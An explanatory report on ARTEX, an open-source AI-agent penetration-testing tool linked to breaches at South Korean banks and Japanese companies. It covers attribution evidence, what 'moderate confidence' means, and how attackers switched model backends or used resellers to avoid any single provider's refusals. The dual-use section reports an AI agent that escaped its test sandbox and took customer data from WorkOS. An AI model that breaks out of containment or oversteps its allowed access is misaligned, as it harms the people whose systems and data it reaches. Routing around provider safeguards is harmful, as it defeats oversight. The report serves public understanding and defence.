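# The October 2026 report linking breaches at Japanese companies to ARTEX, the AI tool used against South Korean banks

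## The case in brief and how intrusions are traced

ARTEX is a penetration-testing tool, software that looks for a computer system's weaknesses by attacking it. Its developer, in China, released it as open source, and a language model plans and runs its steps. In October 2026 two security firms reported that intruders had used it against companies in East Asia. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published by the American firm CrowdStrike on 7 October, described a campaign against South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike judged with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a financially motivated Chinese speaker, as Coker (2026) reported in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. On 19 October the Japanese firm GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae (GMO Ierae) published *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), whose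 title means roughly "AI confirmed as the source of many of the recent intrusions". GMO Ierae had found ARTEX on infrastructure behind attacks on Japanese companies, and it inferred that the same methods had reached Japan. The shared tool does not establish that the same people used it in both countries or that a state was behind them, but press coverage often merged the three claims.

### The traces an intrusion leaves

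Penetration testing is legal because the system's owner has agreed to it. Probing a stranger's website in the same way is a crime in most countries, though the software and technique may be identical. Finding such a tool on a computer therefore does not by itself show wrongdoing. AI makes probing faster and extends its reach. Lee Hyo-jin (2026) explained in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* that hackers once had to test defences, identify weak points and work out how to exploit them by hand. ARTEX can automate the scanning and the search for a route in. It is an AI agent, a language model set up to act through software tools, step after step, with little human input.

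Suppose that an online shop selling kitchenware learns that its customer list is for sale. An investigator starts with the forensic logs, the records on the shop's own systems that she can use to reconstruct what happened. She finds that one internet address sent four thousand requests to the order-lookup page between two and three in the morning, each slightly different from the last, until one returned every customer's details. The address belongs to an attack server, a computer from which the intruder ran tools against victims. The intruder may have rented it, or hijacked it without the owner noticing. By luck, one folder on it is an open directory, which means that anyone who enters its address in a browser can list and read the files, usually because somebody forgot to restrict access. The folder holds a copy of a free penetration-testing tool, a list of eleven other shops and some notes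 in Portuguese.

With that she can publish indicators of compromise, details that let other companies check their own systems for the same attacker. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), an academic account of how investigators work, describes three kinds. An atomic indicator is a single piece of data, such as the server's address. A computed indicator is calculated from data, such as a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that stays the same as long as the file does. A behavioural indicator is a pattern of actions, here the small-hours barrage of requests to one page followed by a bulk download. However, the intruder can move to a new address in minutes, and a hash of the free tool will match every unmodified copy, including those used by honest testers.

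### Tool, operator, group and state

Attribution means judging who carried out an intrusion. Rid and Buchanan argue that it is a matter of degree, not a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. They describe it as moving from technical work on how the intruder got in, to an operational picture of the attack and the attacker's profile, to the strategic question of who is responsible and why, with uncertainty tending to grow along the way. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* instead distinguishes three possible answers, since investigators may trace an intrusion to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, or to the party ultimately responsible.

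A case about a publicly available tool needs a slightly different division from Lin's, into tool, operator, group and state. The software is a weaker clue than the machine, since anyone can have a copy. Group and state should be separate because Lin's responsible party may be a gang or a government.

To identify the tool, an investigator needs the software itself or recognisable traces of it. Robert M. Lee argues in *Structuring Cyber Threat Intelligence Assessments* that an analyst either can or cannot prove that a given program was on a system, and should not attach a confidence label to that finding. In the kitchenware case, the copy in the folder proves that the tool was there. To show that it also took the customer list, the investigator still has to match the tool's records against the shop's logs.

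The rarer a tool is, the more it helps identify the culprit. Rid and Buchanan recount that researchers were reasonably certain the same people wrote Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not in wide circulation. Other code turns up in so many intrusions that it identifies nobody. Suppose a bookshop in the next town also loses its customer list, and its investigator finds the same free tool. That match would not show that the same hackers were behind both thefts, since different people could have downloaded the tool.

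Linking the two thefts to one operator requires evidence of a particular user, such as the same login on the same server, a reused password or nickname, a rental paid from the same account, or session records that continue from one intrusion to the next. Lin points out that such evidence can show that one person was behind two intrusions without revealing who it was, because a signature identifies someone only if there is a database to compare it with. Investigators tend to learn suspects' names from the suspects' own mistakes. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he also used in another post, which gave an email address containing his real name.

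Language and server addresses are weaker clues. The Portuguese notes suggest someone who writes Portuguese, whether in Brazil, Portugal or Angola, or someone who wants investigators to think so. Rid and Buchanan warn that a sophisticated attacker can fake language traces fairly easily. A server's address also doesn't identify the person using it. Lin compares this to a road death, where showing that John Doe's car killed a pedestrian does not prove that John Doe was driving.

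Attributing an intrusion to a group means linking it to several people, or at least to a body of activity that persists beyond one job. Analysts look for infrastructure, methods and choices of target that recur across operations. The security firm TrendAI gathers related intrusions into clusters, gives each cluster a temporary name and only later promotes it to a named "intrusion set", weighting the evidence as it goes. Firms draw the boundaries differently, so one may count a single campaign where another counts two. Shared tools can also mislead analysts. FireEye, another security company, described "digital quartermasters" that supplied the same software to a range of affiliated groups. If the nickname from the kitchenware server also appears on the private forum of a known fraud gang, the gang becomes a lead, although its member may have been working for himself.

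The files on an attack server are rarely enough to show that a state is responsible. Lin, following the researcher Jason Healey, lists degrees of involvement: a government may forbid hacking but fail to stop it, tolerate it, encourage it, direct it or conduct it. Forensic evidence can't settle which of these counts as responsibility. In Lin's scenario, a Chinese citizen in Greece attacks an American military computer. He belongs to a Russian crime gang whose head is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service. One could plausibly blame Greece, China, the gang or Russia.

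Evidence of orders, payments and staff helps at this level, as do intercepted conversations. Rid and Buchanan argue that states with capable intelligence agencies are better placed to collect such evidence than even very able firms. Someone who concluded from Portuguese notes that the hacker was Brazilian, and then that the Brazilian government was responsible, would have none of this evidence.

Private analysts have sometimes traced intrusions to the organisation behind them. In CrowdStrike's Putter Panda report of June 2014, the researcher Nathaniel Hartley started from a handle, "cpyy", that he had found in a set of coordinated breaches. Registration data tied the handle to a person named Chen Ping. Photographs in Chen's online album, some in a folder labelled "office", led to the Shanghai headquarters of a unit of the People's Liberation Army. Hartley could not have identified the unit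 from the malware alone. Rid and Buchanan find his attribution convincing, though they add that FireEye and the Russian firm Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online personas.

### What "moderate confidence" means

Analysts give such judgements confidence labels with published definitions. Under the US intelligence guidelines that Lin reproduces, high confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the question allows a solid answer, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated to support a firmer judgement. Low confidence means that the information is doubtful or fragmentary, or that the analyst has concerns about the sources. The security industry has adopted this scheme. The security firm Sophos and *Words of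 Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, from the American non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), define moderate confidence almost exactly as the government does.

The confidence label grades the evidence behind a judgement, not how likely the judgement is to be true. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is one in two, while someone with a single untested informant may think an event very likely but have low confidence in that estimate. ICD 203, the American standard for intelligence analysis, forbids analysts to mix the two measures in one sentence, according to Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*. Practitioners also dispute whether phrases meant for estimating what may happen are suited to saying who carried out a past act. None of these phrases corresponds to a standard of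 proof in court.

Moderate confidence that an attacker speaks Chinese is therefore a plausible, decently sourced judgement that further evidence could overturn. Headlines seldom state that level of confidence. CrowdStrike's own title refers to an "unknown threat actor". AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) places the suspect in China, based on personal details that CrowdStrike found during its analysis. Coker's article is careful in its text, but its headline uses the words "Chinese hacker". An attacker who speaks Chinese may not be a Chinese citizen, and even one who is may be acting only on his own behalf.

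Lin observes that early judgements are generally less believable than later ones because they are made with less information. CrowdStrike published within days of the campaign it described.

### The two firms and what they sell

CrowdStrike, a Nasdaq-listed company, sells intelligence about attackers and security software called Falcon, which protects customers' computers and cloud systems. Its target customers include banks. In a May 2026 report on threats to the financial sector, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions at financial institutions, which a human attacker steers directly, had risen 43 per cent worldwide over two years. According to Digital Today, the company also leads Project QuiltWorks, an alliance that helps businesses find and fix software flaws discovered by advanced AI models.

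GMO Ierae, part of Japan's GMO Internet Group, offers penetration tests, forensic work, help after an incident, continuous monitoring, training, and security tests for AI applications and AI agents. An invitation to enquire about its testing services appears directly below the text of its 19 October post.

Breached companies hire security firms and give them access to their logs, so these firms see evidence that others do not. The companies want better defences and in some cases, as Kuehn (2023) notes, compensation from an insurer. A firm with many customers can notice the same address in the logs of several victims, none of whom could have seen the pattern alone. Victims seldom publish their logs, which may contain their customers' data and show where their defences are weak.

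Evidence on the attacker's side can disappear quickly. Rid and Buchanan report that when Kaspersky exposed the Careto spying operation in February 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour, after which it was too late to examine the servers.

Outsiders thus depend on the firms' accounts, and the firms profit from attention. Lin lists marketing as a drawback of private attribution because reports bring press coverage, and the race to publish before competitors may lower the quality of the analysis. Private reports also don't go through the interagency review that a government's assessment usually receives. But Lin notes that they give the public unclassified evidence, and that a firm's reputation could suffer if a rival finds flaws in its work. Rid and Buchanan favour publishing as much detail as possible so that other analysts can correct and extend the work.

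Commercial pressure probably affects some levels of attribution more than others. A firm that falsely claims to have found a named program on a server risks being contradicted, because another firm or the police may have examined the same server. The claim that one coordinated attacker was behind many breaches depends much more on judgement, and it also makes a better story.

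## ARTEX: how the tool works and who made it

A user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026. Autumn-27 built it for authorised security testing, according to Zorz's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), but attackers began using it within weeks. gHale's *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (2026) summarises an FBI notice that dates the first malicious campaigns to August at the latest.

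Zorz calls ARTEX open source but does not name its licence, which sets out what others may do with the code. The terms probably made little practical difference, because GitHub's rules let any user "fork" a public project, or make a copy that the original author does not control. Users had made more than 12,000 forks by the time Autumn-27 withdrew the original in October.

### From an objective to an intrusion

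Autumn-27 wrote ARTEX in the Go programming language. It runs on a server that the operator controls through a web console. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an advisory from Cisco's security research group, describes how a run works. The operator enters a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. ARTEX records the systems it has found, their weaknesses and the progress of the work in a graph, a set of linked entries that the agents share.

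Suppose the kitchenware shop from the earlier example hires a tester to find out whether a stranger could reach its customer list. She enters the shop's web address and that objective. The planner might start with tasks such as listing the shop's public pages and identifying the software behind them. If a worker finds a forgotten test copy of the site, the discovery goes into the graph and the planner can create new tasks based on it. A conventional scanner runs a fixed list of checks and the tester decides which results to pursue, whereas with ARTEX the language model makes most of those decisions.

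In a laboratory test by GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys, ARTEX found eight of nine hidden secrets. The agents recovered one of them, a key to an Amazon cloud account, from old versions of a project's code. They had no ready-made scanner for the job, as 葉 (2026) reported in *AI 資安工具 Artex 成駭客武器 偵測企業弱點能力成雙面刃*, a Taiwanese news article on the tool's use for both security and hacking.

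ARTEX automates intrusions from reconnaissance to data theft, according to the FBI notice. It can guess passwords in bulk, copy databases and probe the interfaces through which programs exchange data. In one case Microsoft described, an agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub for leaked passwords to stealing data. The FBI estimates that a complete intrusion takes a few hours.

ARTEX does not include command-and-control software, which attackers use to control machines after a break-in. Operators can add it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other programs, so their capabilities may be quite different. Cisco Talos found ARTEX on servers that also held two command-and-control tools, VShell and AdaptixC2, and GoPhish, a kit for sending phishing emails.

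The operator still chooses the target, the objective, the model and any extra tools, but how much the operator does after that varies. Check Point, an Israeli security firm, was able to look inside attackers' consoles. Its study, *Inside ARTEX* (2026), found that attackers could set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. But Zorz reports that when a group CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX, a human steered the agents at key decision points. Finding ARTEX on a server therefore doesn't show how much of an attack the software carried out alone.

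The console and its records are very important to investigators because ARTEX runs on the attacker's server. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) points out that this leaves no ARTEX program to find on a victim's machine. With only the victim's logs, investigators must infer the tool from patterns of behaviour, such as sign-in attempts exactly one second apart, but similar tools can leave similar patterns. The attack server is much better evidence, and operators often leave it exposed. Matt Snyder of the security firm Aviatrix told reporters that many people who deploy ARTEX are inexperienced and expose their own infrastructure.

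### Why the model can be changed

ARTEX calls an outside language model, the model backend, to decide what to do next; it has no model of its own. Cox (2026) writes in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that an operator can connect a model from Anthropic, DeepSeek or another company. Model companies sell access in broadly similar ways, with text going in and text coming out, so a programmer can support many of them with little extra work. Being able to choose a model also helps honest testers, because models differ in price and ability, and a client may forbid a tester to send its data to a particular company or country.

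The same flexibility weakens any single company's power to stop misuse. A company can refuse suspicious requests or close the account behind them, but the operator can then switch to a competitor. According to Coker, the attacker in the South Korean bank campaign ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model and used models from Zhipu AI and xAI for other work. 商傳媒's *AI代理人成駭客利器 資安平台ARTEX遭濫用竊取憑證* (2026), another Taiwanese report, says Check Point found that the malicious copies it studied mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. Stricter rules at an American company would therefore not have stopped most of those copies.

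Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An operator with suitable hardware can run such a model privately, so no company sees the requests or can block them.

Even a company that sees the requests has trouble telling a tester from an intruder, because a request to look for weaknesses in a login page looks the same whether or not the page's owner has agreed. The planner also divides the work into small tasks, so a single request may reveal little about the overall aim. A model company can still make misuse slower and more expensive, deny attackers its most capable models and keep account records that the police may later want, but it can't disable ARTEX.

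The choice of model is also weak evidence of where an attacker comes from. Anyone can connect a Chinese model to ARTEX, and the attacker in the Korean campaign, whom CrowdStrike judged to be a Chinese speaker, also used an American one. GMO Ierae's post on the Japanese case did not name the models, according to 梅林 (2026) in *日本企業狙う不正アクセスにAI 攻撃者が自律型侵入テスト「ARTEX」を悪用 GMOイエラエ調査*, a report for the Japanese outlet ITmedia.

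### Autumn-27 and the withdrawal of the code

The real name of ARTEX's author is not publicly known, nor is any tie to a company, a university or a government body. Cisco Talos treats the name "Autumn-27" as a pseudonym, and Cox adds that its owner writes in Chinese. 葉 describes an "independent developer" but gives no evidence that the developer is independent. Autumn-27's public statement is in the first person singular, which suggests one person, though several people can share an account.

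After CrowdStrike published its report on 7 October, ARTEX's author, Autumn-27, wrote on GitHub that malicious actors had misused the tool. Autumn-27 denied any association with the attacks and called such use "entirely counter to my original intent". The post also announced that ARTEX's source code would be closed to outsiders and that updates would stop. It is unclear whether a private version exists.

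The Hacker News and 商傳媒 both date the removal to 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike published. 葉 puts it at the end of the month. The earlier date is more likely because two separate counts of the copies that followed start then.

The denial is plausible because thousands of people had the code and could have carried out the attacks without its author. But it rests on the word of an unidentified person who would have had good reason to deny involvement even if they had taken part.

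The Hacker News also says that security firms had already linked ARTEX to "state-aligned intrusions" by the time the code was taken down. This order of events seems wrong. CrowdStrike's report concerned an attacker it judged to be after money. Reports of state-aligned users came later in October, and the best-known case began only around 10 October. The parts of Autumn-27's statement that Cox quotes mention misuse in cyberattacks but not espionage.

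### The copies

The forks stayed available after the original was removed. Within a week 102 variants or copies had appeared, according to 商傳媒. An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the removal, and by 24 November it had nearly 18,500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and more than 6,900 forks. Other people gave the code new names, such as ScopeWeaver and ARTEX-Pro. Cox's *I'm not going to remove the repository* (2026) takes its title from the reply of someone who was still distributing the code.

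The security firm Intezer measured ARTEX's spread by looking for its consoles on the open internet. Every version shows the same small icon in the browser tab, which internet scanners can recognise. The Hacker News reports that Intezer found 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. About 4,200 were online in the final week of the data.

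Intezer counted internet addresses, so an operator who moved a console to a new server counts twice. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less, and many belonged to researchers and professional testers. The count misses any console that its operator had properly hidden. CrowdStrike had drawn the security world's attention to ARTEX on 7 October, so the rise after 8 October doesn't show that the removal backfired.

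A match between two servers is stronger evidence if it dates from before the removal. Subtracting the later consoles from Intezer's total leaves 831 that appeared before then, a period that includes the whole South Korean campaign. ARTEX was still fairly uncommon at that time, so finding it behind two sets of attacks narrowed the list of suspects somewhat. By late November, thousands of consoles were online and the same match meant much less. Even 831 consoles are far too many to identify anyone, though, and the count leaves out every operator whose console was hidden.

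TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* is misleading about these counts. The researchers in that story found more than 1,400 control panels that their operators had left visible. Autumn-27 had given the software away, and nobody had leaked it.

### "Developed in China"

Coker, reporting CrowdStrike's findings, and 梅林 both describe ARTEX as developed in China. The publicly known facts fit that description but don't prove it. The author, who uses the pseudonym Autumn-27, writes in Chinese, but so do many people in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. Among the consoles whose language Intezer could read, 80 per cent were in Chinese, 19 per cent in English and about 1 per cent in Korean. Those shares reflect which version people installed, and the original was in Chinese. CrowdStrike may have better evidence of where the author lives.

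People have run ARTEX from outside the country where Autumn-27 lives, wherever that is. 葉 reports that Storm-3358, a criminal group in Cambodia, used it against financial institutions in South-East Asia. The American software company WorkOS now runs it against its own systems. An ARTEX console on an attack server is therefore poor evidence that the attacker was in China.

Microsoft describes one user of ARTEX, a group it calls Storm-0940, as aligned with the Chinese state. Arghire (2026), in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, uses the stronger term "state-sponsored". If either description is right, hackers who serve the Chinese government have used ARTEX. That wouldn't show that the government commissioned the software or has any connection with the other people who downloaded it.

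### Comparable tools

Other programmers had released similar tools before ARTEX. Gelei Deng and colleagues presented PentestGPT at an academic security conference in 2024. Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) describes the current version, which uses the programming agents Claude Code or Codex to survey a target, break in and write up how it got in, all without human involvement.

PentAGI, an open-source project from the developer VXControl, resembles ARTEX more closely. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes an "orchestrator" agent that receives a goal and coordinates three specialists: a researcher that gathers information, a developer that plans the attack and an executor that runs the commands. Users follow the agents' work through a web interface, as they do with ARTEX. In November 2026, Cisco Talos found more than 700 PentAGI installations that anyone could reach over the internet.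 Check Point had counted 1,608 ARTEX installations about a week earlier, though by a different method. GitGuardian has listed 45 frameworks of this general kind.

A planner with several workers was an established design by July 2026, as was running with little supervision. ARTEX stood out for how fast people adopted it. It was the newest framework in Intezer's comparison and by far the most widely deployed, although the count understates PentAGI's deployment because some of its installations were older than the data.

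There is some evidence that organising agents this way improves their performance. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a trial on a university network of about 8,000 machines, with the owner's consent. It compared ten professionals with six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a new system the researchers built that creates sub-agents as needed. (ARTEMIS is not connected with ARTEX, despite the similar name.) ARTEMIS found nine valid weaknesses and outperformed nine of the ten humans, and 82 per cent of its reports were valid. Existing agents such as Codex did worse than ARTEMIS. The result can't be applied directly to ARTEX, but it makes the speed and reach that investigators have described easier to believe.

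CyberStrikeAI, also written in Go, is a useful comparison because its owner was a known company with a reputation to protect. ThreatBook, a Chinese security firm, bought the project towards the end of September 2026 and withdrew the open-source version about two months later, after attackers had used it to automate intrusions. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the project had more than 1,300 forks before its removal. ThreatBook warned users that copies found elsewhere might be unsafe, but independent copies remained available, so the company had no more success than Autumn-27 in recalling the code.

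### The dual-use question

Penetration-testing tools are "dual-use" by design, meaning that the same functions serve both defence and attack, because testers need to try what an intruder might try to find the same weaknesses. ARTEX cannot reliably check that a system's owner has agreed to a test. CyberStrikeAI's documentation told users to test only systems they owned or had explicit authorisation to test, but attackers could ignore this instruction.

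In October, a security researcher was using ARTEX to measure how well AI agents perform at hacking when the agent escaped its isolated test environment. It broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS and obtained customer data. The company's logs of the break-in would have been hard to tell apart from those of a criminal attack. According to Zorz, WorkOS confirmed in November that the intrusion was unintended, and the researcher confirmed deleting the data without sharing it. WorkOS acknowledged its own failings, including its delay in noticing the intrusion, and then began using ARTEX to look for other gaps in its defences.

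Nobody knows what share of ARTEX's use is malicious. TechRadar reported at least 1,400 exposed ARTEX consoles, and at least a tenth of them were found alongside other malicious tools. Some of that tenth may be used legitimately, because professional security testers also keep offensive software on their servers. The count also leaves out any attacker who runs ARTEX on an otherwise empty server.

The main argument against releasing such tools freely is that they let less skilled people carry out attacks that once took expertise. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) describes a tool that automates hacking even for people with minimal computer skills. Steve Winterfeld of the internet company Akamai similarly says that ARTEX links steps that attackers once had to combine deliberately. Snyder's observation that many operators expose their own servers supports this view, because skilled intruders seldom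 make that mistake. The argument for free release is that defenders are short of expertise too. A small company that could never afford a team of testers can run a free tool against its own website, provided it does so before an attacker does.

Cisco Talos judges that the open-source release, and the copies that remained after it was gone, "almost certainly" helped different groups of attackers adopt ARTEX. That is hard to dispute, but closed source would not necessarily have kept the tool from them. Attackers have long misused two older testing tools, the free, open-source Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, which is sold under a commercial licence.

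## South Korea's bank breaches and CrowdStrike's report of 7 October

ARTEX was just over two months old when South Korean banks began to disclose intrusions. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) dates the first public reports to 30 September 2026. CrowdStrike dated the campaign to late September and early October. When it published its findings on 7 October, the banks were still counting the customers affected.

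### How the count of victims grew

Shinhan Bank, one of the country's five major commercial banks, said within days that the breach had exposed the personal information of about 25,000 customers. The data included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. By 6 October the reported total had reached at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, according to Smalley.

A day later Lee, the Korea Times reporter, wrote that five lenders had reported breaches: Shinhan, KB Kookmin Bank, Hana Bank, Yegaram Savings Bank and BNK Busan Bank. Two more, Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank, had found signs of hacking attempts but had not confirmed any leak. These are probably the same seven institutions that earlier reports described as breached. The police investigation that opened on 6 October also covered seven firms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South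 Korean bank breaches to AI tools*.

The number of affected customers varied widely between institutions. As of 7 October, KB Kookmin had reported 119 and Hana 89. Coker, writing on 8 October, put Yegaram's total at 40,000. That makes the savings bank the largest known victim, although the Reuters reports on CrowdStrike's findings did not mention Yegaram. The four figures add up to about 65,200. If they and the 68,000 total were counted in the same way, the other institutions account for fewer than 3,000 customers.

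By 8 October Reuters had counted at least nine banks. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), which carries the fuller Reuters text, explains that this number covers banks that had disclosed attacks and banks that local media had reported as targets. It therefore includes failed attempts and cases no bank had confirmed, so the rise from five to nine does not mean four more banks had lost data. CrowdStrike said the total number of affected organisations was still unconfirmed.

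The bank breaches were small by South Korean standards. They affected 68,000 people, while the incidents Lee compares them with affected nearly 40 million users of the streaming service Tving in June 2026 and 33 million users of the retailer Coupang in 2025. But officials were alarmed that one wave of attacks had reached so many banks in a few days, apparently with the help of AI.

### Which services the intruder entered

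CrowdStrike described two of the entry points. At one bank, the attacker broke into a service that financial brokers use to check the status of loan applications. At another, the attacker got in through a system that lets employees work from their mobile phones.

CrowdStrike's account, as the press relayed it, does not link these services to named banks. The incomes and loan limits exposed at Shinhan are the kind of data a loan-inquiry service would hold. Local reports trace Hana's breach to a sales-support system, which may be the mobile system. Neither match is confirmed. KB Kookmin's breach exposed the credit card information of 119 customers, which suggests a third kind of service.

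Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Lee that the attackers had entered through the banks' supporting networks, which banks protect less heavily than their core networks. He thought this route explained why the thieves got only some of the information. A service for outside brokers has to be reachable from outside the bank, so a tool that searches the internet for weak points will find it early. Hwang also speculated that the attacks might have been a trial run for something larger.

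Before CrowdStrike published its report, the case that the attackers had used AI rested partly on speed. Lim Jong-in of Korea University argued that AI was very likely involved because human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. This argument is at most suggestive, because a team of people could have prepared for months and then struck every bank in the same week, which would have looked the same to outsiders.

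Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the technology site BleepingComputer, cites the South Korean news agency Yonhap's description of a web page on a server used in the attacks. The page's title contained a Chinese-language phrase associated with ARTEX. Shinhan and the financial authorities had not confirmed at that point that the attacker had used ARTEX against the bank, but by 6 October officials said they believed it. BleepingComputer pointed out that the phrase did not connect the attacks to any particular attacker, and Lim told Lee that a Chinese-language tool was no reason to assume that China was responsible.

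Network addresses did little to identify the attacker. By 6 October the financial authorities had found 33 of them, linked to at least 12 countries and territories, including Japan, the United States, Thailand, Vietnam and Hong Kong. Two days later the police put the number at 28, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). The two bodies may have been using different lists. The police said most of the 28 had been used to hide the attacker's real location. A Japanese address on such a list therefore doesn't connect the Korean campaign with the breaches at Japanese companies.

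### From one address to the attacker's files

CrowdStrike's researchers started with a single network address. Coker reports that they could link all the attacks to it, which must mean all the attacks they examined, because nobody yet knew how many institutions the campaign had reached. One common address is compatible with the longer police list, because an attacker can run tools from one server and send the traffic through many others, which then appear in the victims' logs.

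This first address hosted a running copy of ARTEX and an open directory. The directory contained a markdown document, a plain text file with simple formatting, for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the document was a prompt in Chinese with instructions for a language model on how to conduct penetration tests. Programmers commonly keep such files so that they don't have to retype the same instructions at the start of every session.

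The document also mentioned a second address, in Hong Kong. The server there also had open directories, which held Claude Code session histories, ARTEX configuration files and Claude memory files. These files were stronger evidence than the address alone, which could have belonged to a target, a rented relay or a colleague's machine. CrowdStrike concluded that this server was the attacker's main base. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), a Yonhap report, says that the attacker probably used the first server against the financial institutions.

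A session history records, in order, what the user typed and what the agent did in reply. Memory files are notes the agent carries between sessions, and configuration files contain a program's settings, such as which model ARTEX should call. The victims' logs record only the requests that arrived, but an investigator with the session histories can read the attacker's purpose in their own words.

The files recorded the attacker's activities, including the targets, which overlapped with the institutions already named in the press. BleepingComputer said that this allowed a high-confidence link between the servers and the breaches. CrowdStrike made a separate judgement, with moderate confidence, about who the attacker was.

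CrowdStrike linked the attacks to the address where ARTEX was running, as well as finding an overlap of names. The overlap alone would be weak evidence, because the breaches had been public since 30 September and someone else with a copy of ARTEX could have started probing the same banks after reading about them. Timestamps in the session histories could strengthen the case if they showed work on a bank's systems before that bank disclosed anything. The best test would be to match individual commands in the files with entries in the banks' logs.

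The evidence that ARTEX was used in the attacks is strong. ARTEX was on a server that CrowdStrike connected to the attacks, its settings were on a second server, and Yonhap had reported a trace of it before CrowdStrike published its findings. The evidence that a single operator was responsible is also reasonably good, since the same set of files covers several targets. It is less clear that the operator was one person, because two or three people can share a server and a login. On 8 October the police were still considering both an individual and an organised group.

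Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on attackers, was less cautious when he spoke to reporters that day. He described a human adversary using AI agents and said that AI "allows one human to target many customers in a very short period of time". That is a fair description of what such tools make possible, but it doesn't show how the attacker and the AI divided the work. CrowdStrike found that the attacker mainly used ARTEX to discover weaknesses and break into particular services. The press accounts give no figures for how often a person stepped in to choose a route or correct a mistake.

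### Which model did what

The attacker's copy of ARTEX used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as its main model backend. The attacker used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI, for additional Claude Code sessions.

The second finding is easy to misread because "Claude" is the name of Anthropic's models and "Claude Code" is the name of an Anthropic program that handles files and commands on the user's computer. Like ARTEX, the program relies on a separate language model. That model is usually Claude, but a user can change the settings to send requests to another company's model. CrowdStrike's wording indicates that this happened in at least some of the sessions. Bot Mutiny notes that BleepingComputer's report does not say which model was used in the others.

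Coker and the Korea Times nevertheless both write that the attacker asked Claude about places to sell stolen Korean data, and Reuters lists Claude among the language models used. These accounts may be right, but GLM or Grok may also have answered some of the attacker's requests through Anthropic's program. The files show that the attacker used Claude Code, but as reported in the press, they show less clearly how much Anthropic's own models contributed.

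Anthropic could in principle have refused requests sent to Claude, but not those sent to Zhipu AI or xAI, which its models never received. Claude seems to have had a smaller part in the break-ins than some headlines imply. ARTEX, running mainly on DeepSeek, did most of the searching for weaknesses, while the best-documented requests in Claude Code concern selling data and writing a résumé. However, the Chinese testing prompt shows that the attacker at least planned to use Claude Code for intrusion too.

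DeepSeek may have known little about the attacker. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached the model through an intermediary, likely a reseller of access to language models. A reseller holds its own account with a model company, charges its customers and passes their requests along, so the model company sees one account that mixes many people's requests. The company could still look for suspicious requests, but closing the account would cut off all the reseller's other customers, and payment records would lead only to the reseller. The police might learn more from the reseller, if it keeps records and is willing or legally obliged to hand them over.

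Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, and BleepingComputer's article included no response from it either. No later statement by Anthropic about the case is publicly known. The Reuters text in Claims Journal has no comment from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI or xAI, and it does not mention any company closing an account. Any of these companies could still have acted on an account without announcing it, especially during a police inquiry.

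### The résumé

The most widely reported detail in CrowdStrike's findings came from a Claude Code session in which the user asked for help writing a résumé for a security researcher. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026), which carries the first Reuters report, says that the résumé was to describe results from the hacking activity. The request gave an age of 26, an educational background, a Telegram account and a location in Guangdong province, southern China.

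CrowdStrike thought these details probably belonged to the attacker. The request was among files on the attacker's own server, and the user wanted credit for the intrusions. People who write a résumé normally want an employer to be able to reach them, so they have a reason to be truthful. The user also had no obvious reason to expect a security firm to read the conversation.

But earlier in the session records, the user had given a date of birth in 2007, which would make the person 18 or 19 at the time of the attacks, not 26. The user might be a teenager who added some years to look more experienced or a man of 26 who invented the date of birth, or both the age and the date could be false. Because at least one of them must be wrong, there is less reason to trust the other personal details.

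Even if the résumé had been consistent, it might not have described the attacker. The user might have been writing it for a friend or a paying customer, or might have borrowed a real person's history to make a false identity more convincing. If several people shared the server, the person who wrote the résumé may not be the one who attacked the banks. Someone could also have planted it as a false trail, but they would probably have checked that the age and birth date agreed.

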